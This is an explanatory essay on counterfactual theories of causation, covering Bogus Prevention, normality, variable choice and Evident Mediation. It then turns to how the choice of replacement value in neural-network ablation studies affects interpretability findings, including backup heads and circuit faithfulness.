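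On this view, the comparison with plane crashes is misleading. If someone overestimates the risk of a crash, we can check their estimate against the records. It is harder to say what the subjects in the pen experiment got wrong, because the equations treat the two acts alike but don't determine whether the word "cause" should apply equally to both. Usefulness doesn't settle the question either, because we could get the same practical benefit from judging separately that both acts caused the shortage and that the professor's act is the one to prevent.

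Nappo also thinks that norms help us to assign blame and decide where to intervene, but he thinks they influence our judgments at an earlier stage. Of the many things that make a difference to an outcome, we use our sense of what is normal to pick out a few as causes and treat the rest as background. In his train stories, this selection has already happened, because the descriptions leave out the weather and the engineers' health. That would explain why further information about what is normal doesn't change our verdicts. The pen experiment is a problem for this account, because its story has also narrowed the candidates to two acts, and yet the rule still makes a large difference to how people judge them.

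Halpern and Hitchcock also claim that the mechanisms that make us single out the professor lead us to distinguish between isomorphic cases. The reversed stories count against this. Changing the rule about pens raised the assistant's rating and lowered the professor's, each by about a point. If the same mechanisms produced our verdict on the antidote, making poison lawful and expected should make us more willing to say that the guard's antidote saved the prisoner. It doesn't seem to. Psychologists could check this by giving one group the story of the forgetful executioner and another the original story of the king, then asking both how far they agree that the antidote caused the prisoner's survival. If the ratings were equally low, the verdict on the antidote would need a different explanation from the verdict on the professor.

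## Choosing better variables instead of adding defaults

The story of the forgetful executioner suggests that the antidote saved no one because there was no poison for it to neutralise. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) build on this in their reply, *Cause without Default*. They argue that Z = max(X, Y) is a poor model of Bogus Prevention because it has no variable for the antidote's effect on the poison. A model with such a variable gives the right verdict without defaults.

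### Rules for choosing variables

Even theorists who use defaults accept that an accurate model can leave out too much. For example, when Suzy's rock arrives first, Z = max(X, Y) is still accurate, but Halpern and Pearl had to add variables for whether each rock hits to get the right verdict.

McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, collects the rules for choosing variables that everyone accepts:

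1. *Exclusive values.* Two values of the same variable can't both occur. "Suzy throws" and "Suzy throws hard" can't be two values of one variable, because a hard throw is also a throw.
2. *Exhaustive values.* The values cover every way that part of the situation could have gone. A variable for the colour of a pepper is incomplete if its only values are red and green but the pepper could also have been yellow.
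3. *Distinct variables.* Different variables stand for events that are independent in logic, in meaning and as parts and wholes. "Suzy throws" and "Suzy throws hard" can't be two variables either, because no intervention could produce a hard throw without a throw.

All three rules depend on what could have happened, so what we treat as possible can change a verdict. In one of McDonald's examples, I flip a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the station. Suppose we use one variable for each track, recording whether a train is on it. If we hold the left track empty, as it actually was, and undo the flip, no train arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. But if there could have been only one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other and can't be separate variables. With a single variable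 for the train's track, the train arrives whatever I do, so the flip is not a cause. Most people prefer the second verdict, but a second train is logically possible.

Other rules are more controversial. One requires variables to represent intrinsic properties, roughly those a thing has regardless of anything else. It would exclude a variable for whether I am such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC, which could otherwise count as a cause of Plato's grief. But it would also exclude Xanthippe's becoming a widow, which could well make her sad. Another allows only possibilities we take seriously. It explains why we don't blame the Queen for the death of plants she never watered.

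None of these rules excludes the three-variable model of Bogus Prevention. Its variables are distinct, and poison in the coffee was a serious possibility, since until the last minute the assassin meant to put it there.

### A variable for neutralisation

Blanchard and Schaffer therefore rely on a further rule, which McDonald traces back to Hitchcock. A model should include "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled". In Bogus Prevention, the missing event is the neutralisation of the poison. Let N = 1 if this reaction takes place and N = 0 if it doesn't. It needs both poison and antidote, and the king survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it:

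N = min(1 − X, Y)
Z = max(X, N)

As before, X = 1 means that the assassin adds no poison, Y = 1 that the bodyguard adds antidote, and Z = 1 that the king survives.

| Setting | X | Y | N | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No antidote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison and antidote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison and antidote, with N held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

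McDonald applies the weaker of the two tests from Hitchcock (2001), which Blanchard and Schaffer also use. The only route from the antidote to survival is Y → N → Z, so X is the only variable off the route. There are two cases:

1. If X stays at 1, the king lives with or without the antidote.
2. If we set X to 0, survival does depend on the antidote, but N changes from 0 to 1. The test forbids this because N is on the route and has to keep its actual value.

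Neither setting makes the antidote a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the same result. With poison in the coffee, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote passes test (a). But it fails test (b), because we may return N to its actual value of 0, and then the king dies despite the antidote, as in the last row. In Halpern's 2015 version, the antidote isn't even part of a cause.

If the assassin does add poison, the same equations make the antidote a cause of survival, because the king would have died without it. So the model distinguishes real from bogus prevention. The equations don't depend on the law or the assassin's habits, so the guard's antidote still isn't a cause when the executioner forgets the poison.

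N has to represent the reaction between the poison and the antidote, not just the presence of both. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, stresses that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. The last row of the table describes such an intervention, in which the poison and antidote are both in the cup but don't react. This makes sense if N represents a chemical reaction, but it would be a contradiction if N = 1 just meant that both substances were present.

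### The assassin's restraint

The new equations are the same as those for the trainee assassin and his supervisor. Not poisoning the coffee corresponds to the trainee's shot, the antidote to the supervisor's intention, and the neutralisation to the supervisor's shot. Under the recipes, the assassin's restraint is therefore a cause of the king's survival, because the king dies if we hold N (neutralisation) at 0 and suppose that she poisons the coffee. The antidote is only a backup, with no poison to neutralise.

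This seems a reasonable description of the story. If someone asked why the king was still alive, "the assassin changed her mind" would be a good answer, and "the bodyguard added antidote" would be a bad one. But the match with early preemption creates a new isomorphic pair. Anyone who thinks that the trainee's shot caused the death but that the absence of poison did not cause the survival still gives different verdicts on two situations with the same model. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality theory implies that the absence of poison did not cause the survival.

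Their verdict is more attractive if nobody ever thought of poisoning the king. The coffee still contains no poison, and the equations and values are the same, but it is odd to say that the lack of poison kept him alive. Blanchard and Schaffer can answer that poisoning is no longer a serious possibility, so the model shouldn't include it. The disagreement is then about absences as causes, which philosophers dispute in many other cases too.

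### Which structure is essential?

Blanchard and Schaffer criticise defaults for letting the theorist choose the verdict, and a similar charge applies to "essential structure". If our only reason for calling the neutralisation essential is that including it gives the answer we want, we have replaced one free parameter with another. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that the idea behind their rule, avoiding impoverished models, is vague.

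An example Halpern takes from the philosopher Brad Weslake shows how much can depend on the choice of variables. A lamp has three switches, each of which can be in position −1, 0 or 1, and it is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on. Intuitively, A's position didn't cause this. But if we move B to 1, the lamp stays on when A is at 1 and goes off when A is at 0, so Halpern and Pearl's definition counts A's position as a cause. Halpern notes that defaults don't help here.

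Halpern then describes a lamp that is on if at least one of the three positions is empty. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when at least two switches match, so the equation is the same. But it now seems reasonable to count A's position as a cause, because A helps leave position 0 empty. Halpern distinguishes the two lamps by adding a variable for each position. For the lamp that responds to matches, the variables are for whether each position has at least two switches in it, and A's position is no longer a cause. For the lamp that responds to empty positions, they are for whether each position is empty, and A's position is still a cause.

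If the lamps contain different detectors, that is a real difference, which we could discover by interfering with the detectors. But Halpern also allows variables that have no physical counterpart and only help the modeller organise the story. Two people could then describe the same lamp differently and reach opposite verdicts about switch A, without either making a factual mistake. To avoid this, we need a rule for choosing which variables to add before we know what verdict they will give.

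### Evident Mediation

McDonald's rule uses the distinction between full and partial mediation. A variable W *mediates* between X and Z if X appears in the equation for W, and W appears in the equation for Z. What matters is whether X still appears in the equation for Z once we have added W:

- W *fully mediates* if X no longer appears there. Suppose that only Suzy throws, so that Z = X. If W represents her rock's hitting the window, the equations become W = X and Z = W. The throw affects the window only through the hit.
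- W *partially mediates* if X still appears there. The neutralisation does this, because Z = max(X, N) contains both X and N. The assassin's choice affects the king's survival through the neutralisation and also by a separate route.

We can leave out fully mediating variables, and we have to leave out most of them, since there are countless moments between a throw and a hit. But McDonald's rule, Evident Mediation, requires a model to include every event that would partially mediate between any two of its variables, provided that the model would still be accurate with the event added.

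The rule is needed because the recipes work by holding things fixed, and we can only hold fixed what is in the model. The king's survival doesn't depend outright on the assassin's restraint, because the antidote would have neutralised the poison. It does depend on her restraint if we hold fixed that no neutralisation takes place, which McDonald calls *de facto* dependence. We need this kind of dependence to find preempting causes, and a model without the partially mediating variable can't represent it.

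This justification concerns only the relation between the assassin's choice and the king's survival, not the antidote. The verdict on the antidote follows because the only route from the antidote to survival now goes through N. The rule also explains some standard modelling choices. A model with only the trainee's shot and the victim's death would show no connection between them, since the victim dies either way. The supervisor's shot partially mediates between the two, so we must include it, and the trainee's shot then counts as a cause under the recipes. For the same reason, if Suzy's rock arrives first, we must include a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the window.

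McDonald argues that the rule can be satisfied even though endless possibilities could stop a cause from producing its effect, because most of them don't mediate. For example, a cue ball sinks the eight ball only if nothing blocks it, it doesn't explode, and so on. If there is nothing on the table to block the ball, it goes unblocked whether or not anyone strikes it, so a variable for blocking wouldn't depend on the strike. We need that variable only if the model already includes something that could get in the way.

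It is harder to know when we have found every partially mediating variable. McDonald suggests looking for obvious omissions and checking whether the model agrees with our intuitions about causes. Using intuition as a check brings back part of the original worry, because an unwelcome verdict becomes evidence that a variable is missing. McDonald answers that intuition affects only how we find out whether the rule is satisfied, not what the rule requires. Someone who rejects a verdict has to find the missing event. This improves on "essential structure" because critics can ask whether the proposed event exists and what it depends on.

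### A matching variable for the two rocks

If we can add N to the antidote story, we need a reason not to add a matching variable to Overdetermination. With N = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, N), Billy's throw would no longer be a cause, and the two stories would be isomorphic again.

The obvious candidate for N is Billy's rock hitting the window. But when the rocks arrive together, his rock hits whether or not Suzy throws, so the correct equation is N = Y. McDonald's requirement of accuracy excludes the matching equation, N = min(1 − X, Y), because it would wrongly imply that Billy's rock didn't hit. With N = Y, the hit fully mediates between Billy's throw and the shattering, and we can leave N out.

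A more contrived candidate is "only Billy's rock hits the window". This satisfies the matching equation, since it happens exactly when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and we set N to 0. We would naturally imagine that Billy's rock misses, and the window then stays whole, as the equations imply. So accuracy doesn't clearly exclude this variable.

One response is that "only Billy's rock hits" combines a hit by one rock with the absence of a hit by another, whereas the neutralisation of poison is a single process. We could turn this into a rule by allowing only variables that represent reasonably natural properties. In her survey, McDonald finds that a strict version of such a rule would exclude too many genuine causes, while a loose one would be vague. She also treats absences as events, so she can't reject the contrived "only Billy's rock hits" variable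 just because it involves an absence.

Another response uses the symmetry of the story. If "only Billy's rock hits" is a legitimate variable, so is "only Suzy's rock hits". We can't include both in one model, because they exclude each other and so aren't distinct. In a model with the first variable, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. In a model with the second, the reverse is true. McDonald follows Blanchard and Schaffer in counting something as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model, so if both models are apt, both throws are causes.

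### Hall's neurons again

Figures 12 and 14 of Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, are a harder test, because every neuron already has a variable and any new one has to represent something that happens between neurons. In figure 12, B stops D's signal from making F fire. Let N represent D's signal being blocked at F. The equation for F, which was F = D(1 − B), becomes two:

N = DB
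F = D(1 − N)

D appears in both equations, so N partially mediates between D and F. If the blocking is a distinct event that could have failed to happen, Evident Mediation requires us to include it.

In figure 14, the matching variable would be M = B(1 − D), with F = max(D, M). M would represent F receiving a signal from B but none from D, which resembles "only Billy's rock hits the window". If we reject such variables, figure 14 has no counterpart to the blocked signal, and the two diagrams are no longer isomorphic.

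But breaking the isomorphism doesn't correct the verdict on figure 12. Throughout the table below, A fires and G is silent.

| Setting | C | D | B | N | F | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0, D held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C at 1, N held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third row is the same witness that made C a cause in the original model, and adding N does not exclude it. C is therefore still a cause of E's firing under Hitchcock's tests.

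Blanchard and Schaffer meet the same difficulty in Bogus Antidote, a variant of the story about the assistant bodyguard and Buddy. Here a bodyguard spills the antidote by accident, and an assassin who is obliged to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him then adds the poison. With N for the neutralisation, and T, P and S again for the antidote, the poison and survival, the equations are:

P = T
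N = TP
S = 1 − P(1 − N)

If we hold P at 1 and set T to 0, the king dies, so the antidote still counts as a cause of his survival. McDonald reports that Blanchard and Schaffer still argue that the extra variable is useful, because it represents a way the antidote could have led to the king's death. If we hold N at 0, adding the antidote kills the king, since the assassin adds poison and nothing neutralises it. They think this possibility explains why we are reluctant to say that the antidote saved him. They suggest that if the recipe still gives the wrong verdict, the recipe itself may be at fault. A better one could treat Bogus Antidote and early preemption differently, now that their models differ.

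Their explanation of our reluctance applies to too many cases. If the trainee assassin's bullet had missed, his shot would have saved the victim, because the supervisor would not have fired. So his shot could have had the opposite effect, just as the antidote could have. Yet nobody hesitates to say that the shot killed the victim. A new recipe would have to use some other difference between the stories.

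McDonald is more inclined to accept that the antidote caused the king's survival. For the model to be accurate, the bodyguard must have spilled enough of the right antidote to neutralise whatever the assassin added, and it doesn't seem so wrong to say that spilling *that* caused the king to survive. Our resistance may instead be because we link causation with credit. We normally approve of someone who saves a life, but this bodyguard also brought about the danger. McDonald grants that people who still reject the causal claim have a reason to prefer a theory with defaults, but says such cases seem to be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory to hers.

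Halpern accepts the variable for neutralisation and thinks it is arguably a better solution to Bogus Prevention than normality. He still denies that we can do without normality, partly because of an election example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. A Republican wins by a huge margin in a district where neither Jack nor Jill votes. Jack usually votes Republican, and Jill usually votes Democrat. If enough other people had voted differently, a Democratic vote from either of them would have changed the result, so both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory in the simple model. Halpern uses normality to distinguish the two abstentions, because a Democratic vote would have been normal for Jill but very abnormal for Jack.

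Halpern proves that adding variables can always replace the stronger wording of test (b), which he and Pearl introduced for the story of the prisoner and the loaded gun. In that story, the extra variable represents whether the first man loads the gun and the second man fires it. But Halpern has no similar proof that extra variables can always replace normality, and he suspects that in some cases they can't, however many are added.

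### Verdicts that change as we add variables

If one extra variable can stop the antidote from being a cause, another might make it a cause again. Halpern shows that these reversals can go on forever. He considers only additions that leave the old variables responding to interventions on one another as they did before, and he calls the enlarged model a *conservative extension*.

His proof uses abstract variables, but a series of assassins shows the same pattern:

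1. We start with only the antidote and the king's survival. The king lives either way, so the antidote is not a cause.
2. We add an assassin who refrained from poisoning the coffee. This gives the three-variable model, and the antidote is a cause.
3. We add the neutralisation of that assassin's poison, and the antidote is not a cause.
4. We add a second assassin with another poison, who also refrained. If we suppose that this assassin used the poison, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause again.
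5. We add the neutralisation of the second poison, and the antidote is not a cause.

We can repeat the last two steps with as many assassins as we like. Each new model matches the previous one on the old variables, but the verdict on the antidote keeps changing.

Halpern prevents this with a condition on normality. The condition is that the new variables actually have the values their equations give them, and that any world where they depart from those values is not as normal as the actual world. A witness in which the second assassin adds poison is then not normal enough to count. Halpern proves that, under this condition, a single event that is not a cause can't become one when we add variables. A candidate cause made up of several events can change from non-cause to cause, but it can't go from cause to non-cause and back again.

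Halpern admits that the condition is strong, but he finds it plausible in practice. We usually leave something out of a model because it is in its expected state, and if it mattered in ordinary circumstances, we would probably have noticed already. This reasoning works for assassins nobody has heard of, but it fails for the forgetful executioner because leaving out the poison is itself unexpected. If we begin with a model of the antidote and the prisoner's survival and then add the executioner's omission, the antidote becomes a cause even if we take normality into account. We have to add the neutralisation to correct this.

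Evident Mediation prevents the alternation in the assassin story without using normality. It requires that whenever we add an assassin to a model that contains the antidote, we also add the neutralisation of that assassin's poison. The second and fourth models leave this out, so they aren't apt, and the antidote is not a cause in any of the apt models in the series. McDonald thinks her rule probably makes a separate stability requirement unnecessary, but she leaves a full discussion for later work.

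Some changes of verdict are harmless. If we model Overdetermination with only Billy's throw and the window, the window breaks whatever he does, so his throw is not a cause. If we add Suzy's throw to the model, Billy's throw becomes a cause. We want a theory to allow this change, because the smaller model leaves out something important.

Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, therefore asks only that verdicts survive the removal of *inessential* variables. He defines these for two kinds of variable:

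- An exogenous variable is inessential if we can replace it with its actual value and every remaining equation can still produce all the values of its variable. For a match lit in ordinary air, oxygen is inessential, because the fire still depends on the match. In Overdetermination, Suzy's throw is essential. If we fix it at 1, the equation gives Z = 1 whatever Billy does.
- An endogenous variable is inessential if it lies on a simple chain and the remaining equations can still produce all their values after we remove it. It must have a single parent, meaning a variable in its equation, and appear in at most one other equation. Its parent must not also appear in that other equation.

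Gallow argues that the recipes of Hitchcock, and of Halpern and Pearl, fail this requirement even in early preemption. We can see why by adding a variable D for the flight of the trainee's bullet. As before, C is the trainee's shot, A the supervisor's intention, B the supervisor's shot and E the death:

D = C
B = A(1 − C)
E = max(B, D)

The recipes count C as a cause by holding B at 0. But A is inessential. Replacing it with its actual value of 1 leaves B = 1 − C. B now lies on a simple chain from C to E, so it is inessential too, and we can remove it:

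D = C
E = max(1 − C, D)

If C is 0 in this smaller model, E is 1 whatever the value of D. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot under any witness, so the shot no longer counts as a cause under the recipes. McDonald can reply that the fuller model is also apt, and that one apt model is enough. Gallow objects that this kind of answer makes it hard to establish that something is *not* a cause, because we would have to check every correct model.

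Gallow's own theory starts from only the equation for the effect, with its inputs at their actual values. In the smaller model, C has the actual value 1, so the death depends on the bullet's flight, and the flight depends on the shot. Gallow links these dependences into a chain, much as Lewis did, and adds conditions to exclude the chains that Lewis wrongly counted as causation.

This makes verdicts more stable, but Gallow still uses defaults. He needs them to distinguish early preemption from the story of the boulder and the hiker, which has the same equations and values. He wants to count the trainee's shot in the first case as a cause of death, but not the boulder's fall in the second as a cause of survival. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) again relies on a prior distinction between default and deviant states.

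## Ablation in neural networks and the choice of replacement value

A neural network computes its output in many steps. Each step produces a number or list of numbers, called its activation, that depends on the input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to study. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, components are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, or MLP blocks, which process each position separately. To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation with some other value, run the rest of the network as usual, and see how the output changes.

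An ablation is an intervention on a causal model, and the model is the network itself. Unlike people who study examples about assassins and bodyguards, researchers here know every equation and can rerun the network as often as they like, so they never have to guess what would have happened.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that causal work on neural networks takes Lewis's counterfactual theory for granted. On this theory, saying that an output E needed a component C means that if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred. But a component always has some activation, so "if C had not occurred" has no definite meaning until the researcher chooses a number to replace that activation. Hall's rock in a sealed room raised the same problem, since we could replace the rock with empty space or with air.

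### Four replacement values

Researchers mostly choose among four options:

- *Zero.* They set the activation to 0, or to a list of 0s.
- *The mean.* They use the component's average activation over a set of inputs.
- *A resampled value.* They use the activation that the component has on another input. This may be a random input or one that closely matches the original, such as the same sentence with different names.
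- *An optimised constant.* They search for the single value, the same for every input, that lets the rest of the network do best.

A small network shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Let its output be y = 2h + g, where h and g are the activations of two components. On the input we are studying, h = 3 and g = 4, so y = 10. Across all inputs, g is 1 half the time and 4 the other half. If we set g to zero, y falls to 6, and the second component seems important.

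Now suppose that the component stores k = g − 4 instead of g, and that the last step adds the 4 back:

y = 2h + k + 4

The network gives the same output as before on every input. But k is already 0 on the input we are studying, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the component seems to have no effect on the output.

The component could also store s, the square of g, so that y = 2h + √s. The table gives the value of y under each ablation. For resampling, the replacement value comes from an input where g = 1. The optimised constant minimises the average squared change in the output.

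| Replacement value | Component stores g | Component stores g − 4 | Component stores g² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zero | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Resampled value | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Optimised constant | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The mean of g is 2.5 and the mean of k is −1.5, so both give y = 8.5. But the mean of s is 8.5, and its square root is about 2.92, so y is about 8.9.

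### Which ablations survive a change of coding

The three versions of the network are isomorphic in the sense defined earlier. If we pair g = 4 with k = 0 and g = 1 with k = −3, the equations and actual values match. Zero ablation still treats g and k differently, because it replaces each with 0, and g = 0 is not paired with k = 0. In effect, zero ablation makes 0 the default state of every component.

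To see what happens in general, suppose that a component stores f(a) in place of a, where f gives a different result for each activation, and that the next step undoes f before doing anything else. Replacing a with r in the original network then has the same effect as replacing f(a) with f(r) in the recoded one. Whether an ablation survives the recoding depends on whether its replacement value changes from r to f(r):

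- A resampled value always does. If the component's activation on the other input was r, the recoded component's activation on that input is f(r).
- The mean does if the average of f(a) equals f of the average. Linear recodings with a shift, f(a) = ma + c, guarantee this. Any other continuous recoding breaks it for some set of activations.
- Zero does only if f(0) = 0. Among the linear recodings, this leaves only rescaling, where c = 0. Squaring also leaves zero in place, which is why zeroing g² gives 6 again.

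Any recoding preserves the optimised constant as long as the search covers the corresponding values, because the searches before and after recoding then choose from the same set of possible outputs. The methods researchers use to find the constant are less robust to recoding. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant in small steps for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the result no longer improves. Both the starting point and the step size depend on the coding.

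*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the search by approximating the loss, a measure of the network's error, with a quadratic. The best constant is then a weighted mean of the activations, minus a correction for the slope of the loss. Activations where the loss curves more sharply get more weight. In the small network, this formula is exact when the component stores g, because the curvature is the same everywhere and the correction is zero. When the component stores g², the loss curves 16 times as sharply at s = 1 as at s = 16, so the formula gives a constant of about 1.88, and y is 7.4 instead of 8.5.

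Recodings like the shift from g to k occur in practice. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, and in some models each value includes a fixed vector, the value bias. The weights add up to 1, so the bias passes through the average unchanged. The documentation for *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of the TransformerLens software library for interpretability research, describes an option that moves the value bias out of the head's values and into the bias of its output. The option doesn't change the model's behaviour, but ablating the head by setting its averaged values to zero removes the value bias only if the option is off.

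A related problem affects many saliency methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model, yet many methods gave misleading scores. The researchers proposed that a reliable method should respond to such a change only if the model does.

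Resampling gives the same result however we recode the component's information, but this doesn't make it the right choice, because the result still depends on which other input we use. In the small network, resampling from an input where g = 4 leaves the output at 10, while resampling from one where g = 1 lowers it to 7. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a component's importance as a random variable that depends on both the original input and the input that supplies the replacement. They measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. A connection's effect typically varied by about half its average size from one pair of inputs to another.

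### Is zero special?

A defender of zero ablation can reply that some of these recodings are impossible in real networks. One common type of neuron never outputs a negative number, so it could store g but not k, which is −3 half the time. Such a neuron outputs zero when its input is below the threshold for activating it, much like the silent state in Hall's diagrams.

The reply is even stronger for sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these separate networks to rewrite activations as long lists of features, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled, but makes an exception for units like these features, whose default value is 0.

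Zero is harder to defend for attention heads and MLP blocks, whose outputs can be positive or negative. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. A zero output leaves the total unchanged, so zeroing a head's whole output has the same effect as deleting the head. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero arbitrary and see no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, training has adjusted the later components to that vector, and removing it may disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing that depends on the input.

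*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its mean over a set of reference inputs and its deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the small network, g = 4 consists of a mean of 2.5 and a deviation of 1.5, so zero ablation lowers y by 4 and mean ablation lowers it by 1.5. The drop of 4 is the effect of deleting the component, while the drop of 1.5 is the effect of what it added on this input beyond its usual contribution.

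If this is right, the two ablations should agree when the mean is close to zero and diverge when it isn't. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides a test, comparing the losses in accuracy when the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a grammatical contrast in each of seven language models were ablated, once with zero and once with a mean. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where the average activations were about a ten-thousandth or less, the correlation between the two sets of losses was between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differed significantly from zero, it was 0.541, and in Gemma it was 0.766. So a researcher can check in advance whether the choice between zero and the mean is likely to matter for a particular model.

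### The case for an optimised constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the optimised constant because they think a component's importance depends on how well the model could have done without it. They take "without it" to mean that the replacement carries no information about the input. A fixed value or a value from an unrelated input meets this condition, but a value from a matched input may not, because the match can reveal something about the original input.

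Replacing an activation can delete information that the rest of the network needs. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In the small network, replacing g = 4 with 1 removes the information that g was 4 and makes the last step compute as if g were 1. The inserted value can also conflict with what other components have computed, which may make later activations unlike any that occurred in training.

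Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of deletion, so they choose the replacement that gives the lowest expected loss. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can do better than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the small network, the average squared error is 4.5 with random resampling and 2.25 with the best constant, which here is the mean. Both replacements remove all the information about g, so Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

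The choice of replacement value can make a large difference to the measured loss. One experiment ablated each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name of the other person. For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss with zero, 17.7 per cent of the loss with resampling and 33.0 per cent of the loss with the mean.

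The proof guarantees that the optimised constant will give the lowest loss, so these figures show how much the choice matters but not which choice is right. A better argument for the method is that its ranking of the components is the closest to the one produced by ablation with matched inputs. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for random resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. This argument will persuade only those who already trust matched inputs. Li and Janson trust them to some extent, because a matched input shares most of its words with the original, so it is less likely to introduce a conflict.

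The optimised constant also depends on the task. If every correct answer is a name, a constant that pushes the model towards names will lower the loss, so the ablated component still helps the model. The method measures how much worse the model performs when a component can't respond to differences between inputs, which isn't the same as how much worse it would perform without the component.

### A contributor and a safeguard

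Even if everyone agreed on a replacement value, two units could respond the same way to every ablation but have different roles. The following example uses two small networks whose units are either on (1) or off (0).

In the first, units u and v each detect a sign that a sentence is a question. The network prints a question mark if either is on, so y = max(u, v). Both are on for the sentence we are studying.

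The second network prints a full stop unless a suppressor is active and the safeguard unit that can cancel it is off. Let m be 1 when the suppressor is inactive and 0 when it is active, and let w be 1 when the safeguard is on and 0 when it is off. Then the output is y = max(m, w). On the sentence we are studying, m and w are both 1.

The unit v is a redundant contributor, like Billy's throw, while w is an unused safeguard, like the antidote. In the table, "the unit" and "its partner" are v and u in the first network, and w and m in the second. Ablation sets a unit to 0.

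| Setting | Contributor network | Safeguard network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 |
| The unit ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Its partner ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Partner ablated, the unit's onward signal held at its original value | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are the same for both networks. Resampling can't distinguish the networks either, because it can only leave a unit as it is or switch it off. If the second network had stored the suppressor as 1 when active, zeroing it along with the safeguard would have left the output at 1 and distinguished the two networks, but only because the coding happened to use 0 for the suppressor's inactive state.

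The last row separates the networks by looking at what happens between the unit and the output, as Blanchard and Schaffer did with the neutralisation of the poison. In the contributor network, v sends a signal d to the last step, so d = v and y = max(u, d). In the safeguard network, w acts through a cancelling unit, n, which turns on only if the suppressor is active and the safeguard is on:

n = min(1 − m, w)
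y = max(m, n)

On our two sentences, d is 1 and n is 0. If we hold each at that value and ablate the partner, the question mark still appears but the full stop doesn't. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, so they can look for the cancelling unit directly. But there may be no such unit: if the last step computes max(m, w) in a single operation, nothing in the network corresponds to the extra variable.

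We can also try to tell the two networks apart by looking at other inputs. Suppose u is off on half of all sentences and the suppressor is active on one in a hundred. If we ablate the unit and resample its partner at random, the output disappears half the time in the contributor network but only 1 per cent of the time in the safeguard network. However, this method treats the usual state as the default, so it would not separate the networks if the suppressor were also active on half of all sentences.

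Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. On an ordinary sentence where u and v are both off, turning on v produces a question mark. On an ordinary sentence where the safeguard is off, the suppressor is usually inactive, so turning on the safeguard changes nothing. The two networks have matching equations, so the difference comes from which inputs are ordinary, as it does with resampling.

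It is unclear how often real networks contain redundant contributors of this kind. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one makes a visible difference. For this reason, Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had already found preemption in backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over its function, like the trainee assassin's supervisor.

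Ablating heads one at a time tends to miss these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in GPT-2 small by ablating heads together, and compares the resulting ranking with one based on single ablations. The score is the chance that a method ranks a real backup above another head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Single ablation scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on whether the replacement was zero, the mean, a resampled value or random noise. Joint ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the same replacements. For this problem, which components we ablate together matters much more than what we replace them with. But joint ablation finds components that would matter if others were missing, which is true of both contributors and unused safeguards.

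### Testing the same circuit in different ways

Many ablation studies look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for most of its performance on some task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still does the task. If it does, they call the circuit faithful. The result depends on the replacement value, because the circuit still receives input from the ablated components.

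*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. The circuit's discoverers had replaced the heads outside it with their mean activations over similar sentences containing three different names. They found that the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

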